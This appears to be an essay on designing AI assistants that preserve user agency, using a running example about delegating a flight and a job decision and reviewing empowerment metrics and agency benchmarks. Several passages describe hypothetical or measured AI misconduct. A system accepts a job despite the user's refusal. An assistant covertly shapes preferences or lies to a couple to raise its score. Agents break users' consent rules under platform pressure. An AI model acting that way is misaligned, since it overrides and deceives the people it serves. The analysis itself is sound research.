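Suppose the system finds flights that are $36 cheaper on average than the ones Lena finds, but one booking in fifty contains a mistake that costs her $300. The mistakes cost an average of $6 per booking, so the expected gain is $30. The other invented figures are in the table, with those for the job in points of life satisfaction.

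| | Flight: system books | Job: system recommends | Job: system accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in results | $30 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Effort saved | $20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Value lost in the process | $2 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cost of eroded ability | $3 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Net benefit | $45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The gain from a recommendation is 0.48 because Lena expects to follow it 80% of the time, and 80% of 0.6 is 0.48.

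Lena should clearly let the system book the flight, but for the job she should only take its recommendation. A recommendation leaves her 0.39 points better off than deciding unaided, while letting the system accept a job leaves her 0.20 points better off. Moving from recommendation to acceptance gains her another 0.14 in results and effort but loses her another 0.33. She should therefore apply the rule to each further step of delegation, because comparing only full delegation with no help would seem to favor letting the system accept the job.

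This also makes the rule easier to use, because Lena only has to judge whether making the final choice is worth more than 0.11 points to her, which is the 0.14 minus the extra 0.03 for eroded ability. She doesn't need a precise value for choosing her own job, which nobody knows how to measure. The 0.14 is right only if she is wrong whenever she rejects the recommendation. If she sometimes rejects it because she knows something the system doesn't, the gain from letting the system accept is smaller.

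### Where the rule fails

The rule can help Lena decide what to hand over, but it doesn't determine what the system may take over. If the gain were large enough, a system that followed the rule would accept the job even if Lena had told it not to. On Groll's view, her refusal would be enough to rule that out.

Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, describe several ways for designers to handle conflicts between values. Designers can put the values on a common scale and find the best total, as the rule does, or set a minimum for each value that every acceptable design must meet. They can also specify a value differently or invent something that avoids the conflict. A minimum suits refusals well. The system would never act against Lena's instructions, whatever the gain, and she could use the rule to choose among the remaining arrangements. But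 some of her refusals will be mistakes, and the system will have to respect those too.

The rule also treats each loss separately. Lena might delegate 300 small decisions a year and lose almost nothing each time. But if Raz is right that people shape their lives through successive decisions, the last few she keeps may be worth much more than the first few she gave away. The rule also counts only Lena's losses, although Jonas may have a claim to take part that she can't waive.

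### Counting what a person can bring about

Designers have to make an instruction to respect someone's agency more precise before a machine can follow it. One candidate is *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions could affect what happens later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because owning one gives them more options.

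The standard definition is

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of acting, of I(action; later state)

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the later state. If Lena has three offers and can take any of them for certain, her empowerment over which job she gets is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With one offer it is zero. It is also zero if the system will accept the same job whatever she tells it.

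Designers like empowerment because an assistant can increase it without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that clears a path for someone and leaves them to reach the goal themselves, which is somewhat slower. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take rather than the maximum influence they could have.

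Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a programming assistant. Programmers complain that such assistants start well and then write the wrong thing. The researchers took code that people had written, used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was, and trained the assistant to complete only the predictable stretch. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of the whole stretch falls from 0.95 to 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.23. If the threshold is 0.5, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer, who has a real choice to make there.

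In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, users accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and they deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study is small, but it suggests that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. A similar assistant for job applications would fill in Lena's employment history and stop at the question about why she wanted the job.

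Predictability is a poor guide to importance, however. Lena's choice between an aisle and a window seat may be hard to predict but matter little to her. If everyone who knows her can tell that she will take the job at the hearing-aid firm, an assistant that makes all predictable decisions for her would accept it.

Both versions of empowerment also fail to detect manipulation. A system can covertly influence which of the three offers Lena wants while leaving all of them open, so her empowerment stays at 1.6 bits. Effective empowerment is zero for a woman who is certain to choose the hearing-aid firm, because knowing her action reveals nothing if it was never in doubt. An assistant could therefore raise her score by making her less certain of her choice.

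Increasing one person's empowerment can also reduce other people's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so nobody else can plan their work. They simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid shared by its user and a bystander. Helping the user reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the grids, depending on the condition. The simulation was very different from an office, and the rate depended heavily on what the assistant was trying to maximise. But the assistant's objective did not account for the bystander, and that would be true in an office as well.

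### A better score

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair several of these faults. For each of many possible goals, they take the probability that a person would achieve it if it were her goal, allowing for her mistakes. They raise each probability to a power greater than one, add the results and take the logarithm. They suggest squaring, which favours a few reliable options over many doubtful ones.

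Suppose Lena is eight times as likely to pick the job she wants from a list as she is to pick each of the others.

| Jobs on the list | Chance she picks the one she wants | Ordinary empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 1.6 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 7 | 57% | 2.8 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 20 | 30% | 4.3 bits | 0.8 bits |

Ordinary empowerment always increases with the length of the list, but Heitzig and Potham's score is highest at seven jobs, because beyond that her extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice.

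The same reasoning gives the system an incentive to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. In one example, the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the system should ask her to confirm once. Asking more often would delay what she wants, and she may fail to confirm a correct order. The combined score across people gives the most weight to those with the least power, which would offer some protection to a bystander.

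Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might still give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to achieve. For example, it could falsely tell Lena and Jonas each that the other is keen to move, so that they stop arguing and get on with their lives. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such lies, but they aren't sure whether effects that increase people's overall power count as undesirable. This effect is surely undesirable, because Lena and Jonas would each be agreeing to something the other never said.

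### What a person is free to do

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) takes a different approach, which draws on work by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. It defines a person's *freedom* as the set of lives she could actually lead, given her resources, her characteristics and her society. For example, a library gives her little freedom to read if she can't get to it. Her *real freedom* includes only the lives in that set that keep her above a minimum in certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over her environment.

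The model separates this from her preferences, which it divides into two kinds. Her *life plan* reflects her considered values, which the model scores on several dimensions without adding up the scores. Her *mundane preferences* are whatever else moves her to choose. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone satisfies a mundane preference, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. To benefit her meaningfully, a system must improve her real freedom or help with her life plan.

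Unlike any count of options, this explains why Lena gains nothing from seventeen more jobs she would never consider. It also suits hard choices, because the model can leave two jobs unranked when one is better for her evenings and the other is better for deaf children.

London and Heidari allow a system to remove some of Lena's options if it offers one that is better by her own values. Suppose the system withdrew her from all three applications and signed her up for a fourth job that was better on every dimension she cares about. By their definition, it would have assisted her, though she had no say. They could reply that control over one's environment is a basic capability, or that making the choice may be one of Lena's considered aims. Either reply could work, but only if the system's builders remembered to include that capability or aim.

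The model also treats Lena's values as fixed. A system that taught her to care mainly about pay, and then measured its success by her new values, could report a great improvement. London and Heidari don't intend designers to automate compliance with their criteria, and these cases suggest they are right.

Their conditions for justified paternalism are more useful in practice. A friend may pull you off the wrong train if he knows where you want to go, you have missed some fact, he has no time to tell you and he doesn't use excessive force. A system that can send Lena a message will rarely lack the time to tell her what she has missed, so it will rarely meet these conditions. If it notices that her flight lands a day after the conference, it should tell her.

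### How do current models do?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they think support human agency. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Accepting an odd value that the user holds | 42.1% |
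| Correcting misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

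Results varied widely by company. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on deferring important decisions and xAI's averaged 17.8%, but Anthropic's did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Newer models weren't consistently better. Among the latest models, the four best at asking questions scored between 62% and 81%, but Anthropic's models became much worse at maintaining social boundaries.

The low score for deferring decisions is less damning than it looks. In each test, the user asked the model to make the decision, promised to act on the answer and gave a reason for asking, such as stress. Models typically hesitated and then recommended something. Recommending something is risky when the model has only a few sentences about the person's life. But a person can autonomously ask for a recommendation, or even hand over the decision, and a test that always rewards refusal can't account for this.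 Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the scores as targets.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with longer conversations, in which ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, talked to simulated teenagers and adults for six turns. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56.0% of conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 43.9%. The averages for the whole benchmark were higher, at 68.7% and 53.1%. On measures adapted from HumanAgencyBench, the figures were 72.7% and 45.8%. We can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since 2025, because the scoring and the conversations are different.

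One conversation closely resembles Lena's case. A simulated user was choosing between a secure job with no prospects and a better one that meant moving away from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra suggested a way to compare them and asked about money, career growth and whether the move could be undone. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The user challenged this, and Terra admitted that it had sounded too certain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the reply as a failure. The false certainty was a failure, but a plain recommendation that stated its doubts would have been reasonable, because the user had asked for one.

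Experts disagree about such cases too. On four measures that several reviewers assessed, pairs of reviewers agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. Tests with simulated users also can't show how advice affects a person's life. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes reporting several dimensions of agency instead of one score, and checking whether repeated support leaves people more or less able to act without it. This would take months with real users, but it would come much closer to measuring the effects that matter.

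### Judging first and answering questions

Lena could rank the jobs herself and write down her ranking before she sees the system's. She would then have to think about the jobs, and any differences between the two rankings would show her which ones to look at more closely. Researchers call designs that make people think before relying on advice *cognitive forcing*. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites, found that these designs can reduce over-reliance on AI.

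Thinking through a decision before getting help takes effort, which people often avoid. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may prefer worse help if it is less mentally demanding. In their bargaining game, having players draft a move before the coach commented didn't significantly raise the groups' gains. So thinking first may protect a person's judgment without improving the result, which makes it worth the effort when choosing a job but not when choosing a flight.

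A system can also ask questions instead of answering. It might ask Lena what she would regret most about turning down the hearing-aid firm, which leaves her to weigh the options herself. But Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people and can become a burden, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess. The user who lost patience with Terra was tired of conditional advice.

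Asking a user more questions doesn't necessarily show more respect. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents on platforms whose interests conflicted with the user's, and separated questions an agent must ask from those it shouldn't. The models most faithful to the user were also the least intrusive. For the flight, an agent should probably ask whether Lena minds giving the airline her passport number early, but it doesn't need to ask whether she wants the cheaper of two identical seats.

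### Approvals, vetoes and undoing

If an agent has to ask for approval before it acts, people may soon approve everything without reading it. That habit would also weaken the human oversight that EU law will require for high-risk systems. Some indirect evidence of the problem comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. In one pattern, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, received scripts with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and seemed to use them almost word for word. Claude couldn't send the messages, so the users had to approve each one by sending it themselves, but some people still regretted messages Claude had written for them.

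One remedy is to ask less often. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions for Lena and gets two wrong. If it asks her about all 100 and she properly reads one request in ten, she will catch 0.2 mistakes on average. Suppose instead that it asks only about the ten actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and that one of the mistakes is among them. If she properly reads nine of those ten requests, she will catch 0.9 mistakes on average. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on how well the agent can tell which actions matter, but they show how asking for fewer approvals could give her more control.

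A veto period requires even less of Lena, because the agent goes ahead unless she objects in time. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a veto period but didn't test the idea. A veto suits decisions where little harm follows if Lena misses the message. For the job, the system should need a definite yes, because her silence might mean only that she forgot.

Being able to undo a decision helps only if undoing it takes little money and effort. Lena could have the agent buy refundable tickets, but they might cost $40 more, while the mistakes they protect against cost her $6 per booking. Spending a minute checking the confirmation would be much better value, provided she could still correct the booking. She can also leave a job, but by then she may have moved house for it.

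### Limits on scope

Lena can limit an agent's scope in advance, so the limits don't depend on her attention on the day. She can tell it to spend no more than $400, book only for certain dates and share only her name and passport number. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) recommends letting people override the system and supporting *collective* autonomy, which designers often neglect. For instance, a household agent could refuse to sign a lease until both Lena and Jonas had agreed.

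Limits on an agent work only if the agent keeps to them. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, the platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent were the pressures that mattered most, while the order in which the platform listed options mattered less. Giving the models a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap between them and a simple agent that followed fixed rules. All 17 models tested were open-weight, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

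For the flight, Lena might be better off with a fairly simple program that can't exceed its instructions. Fixed rules help less with the job. She can set a minimum salary and rule out certain cities, but she can't list in advance everything that might make an offer wrong for her. She may only recognise a problem when she reads the contract or meets the people she would work with.
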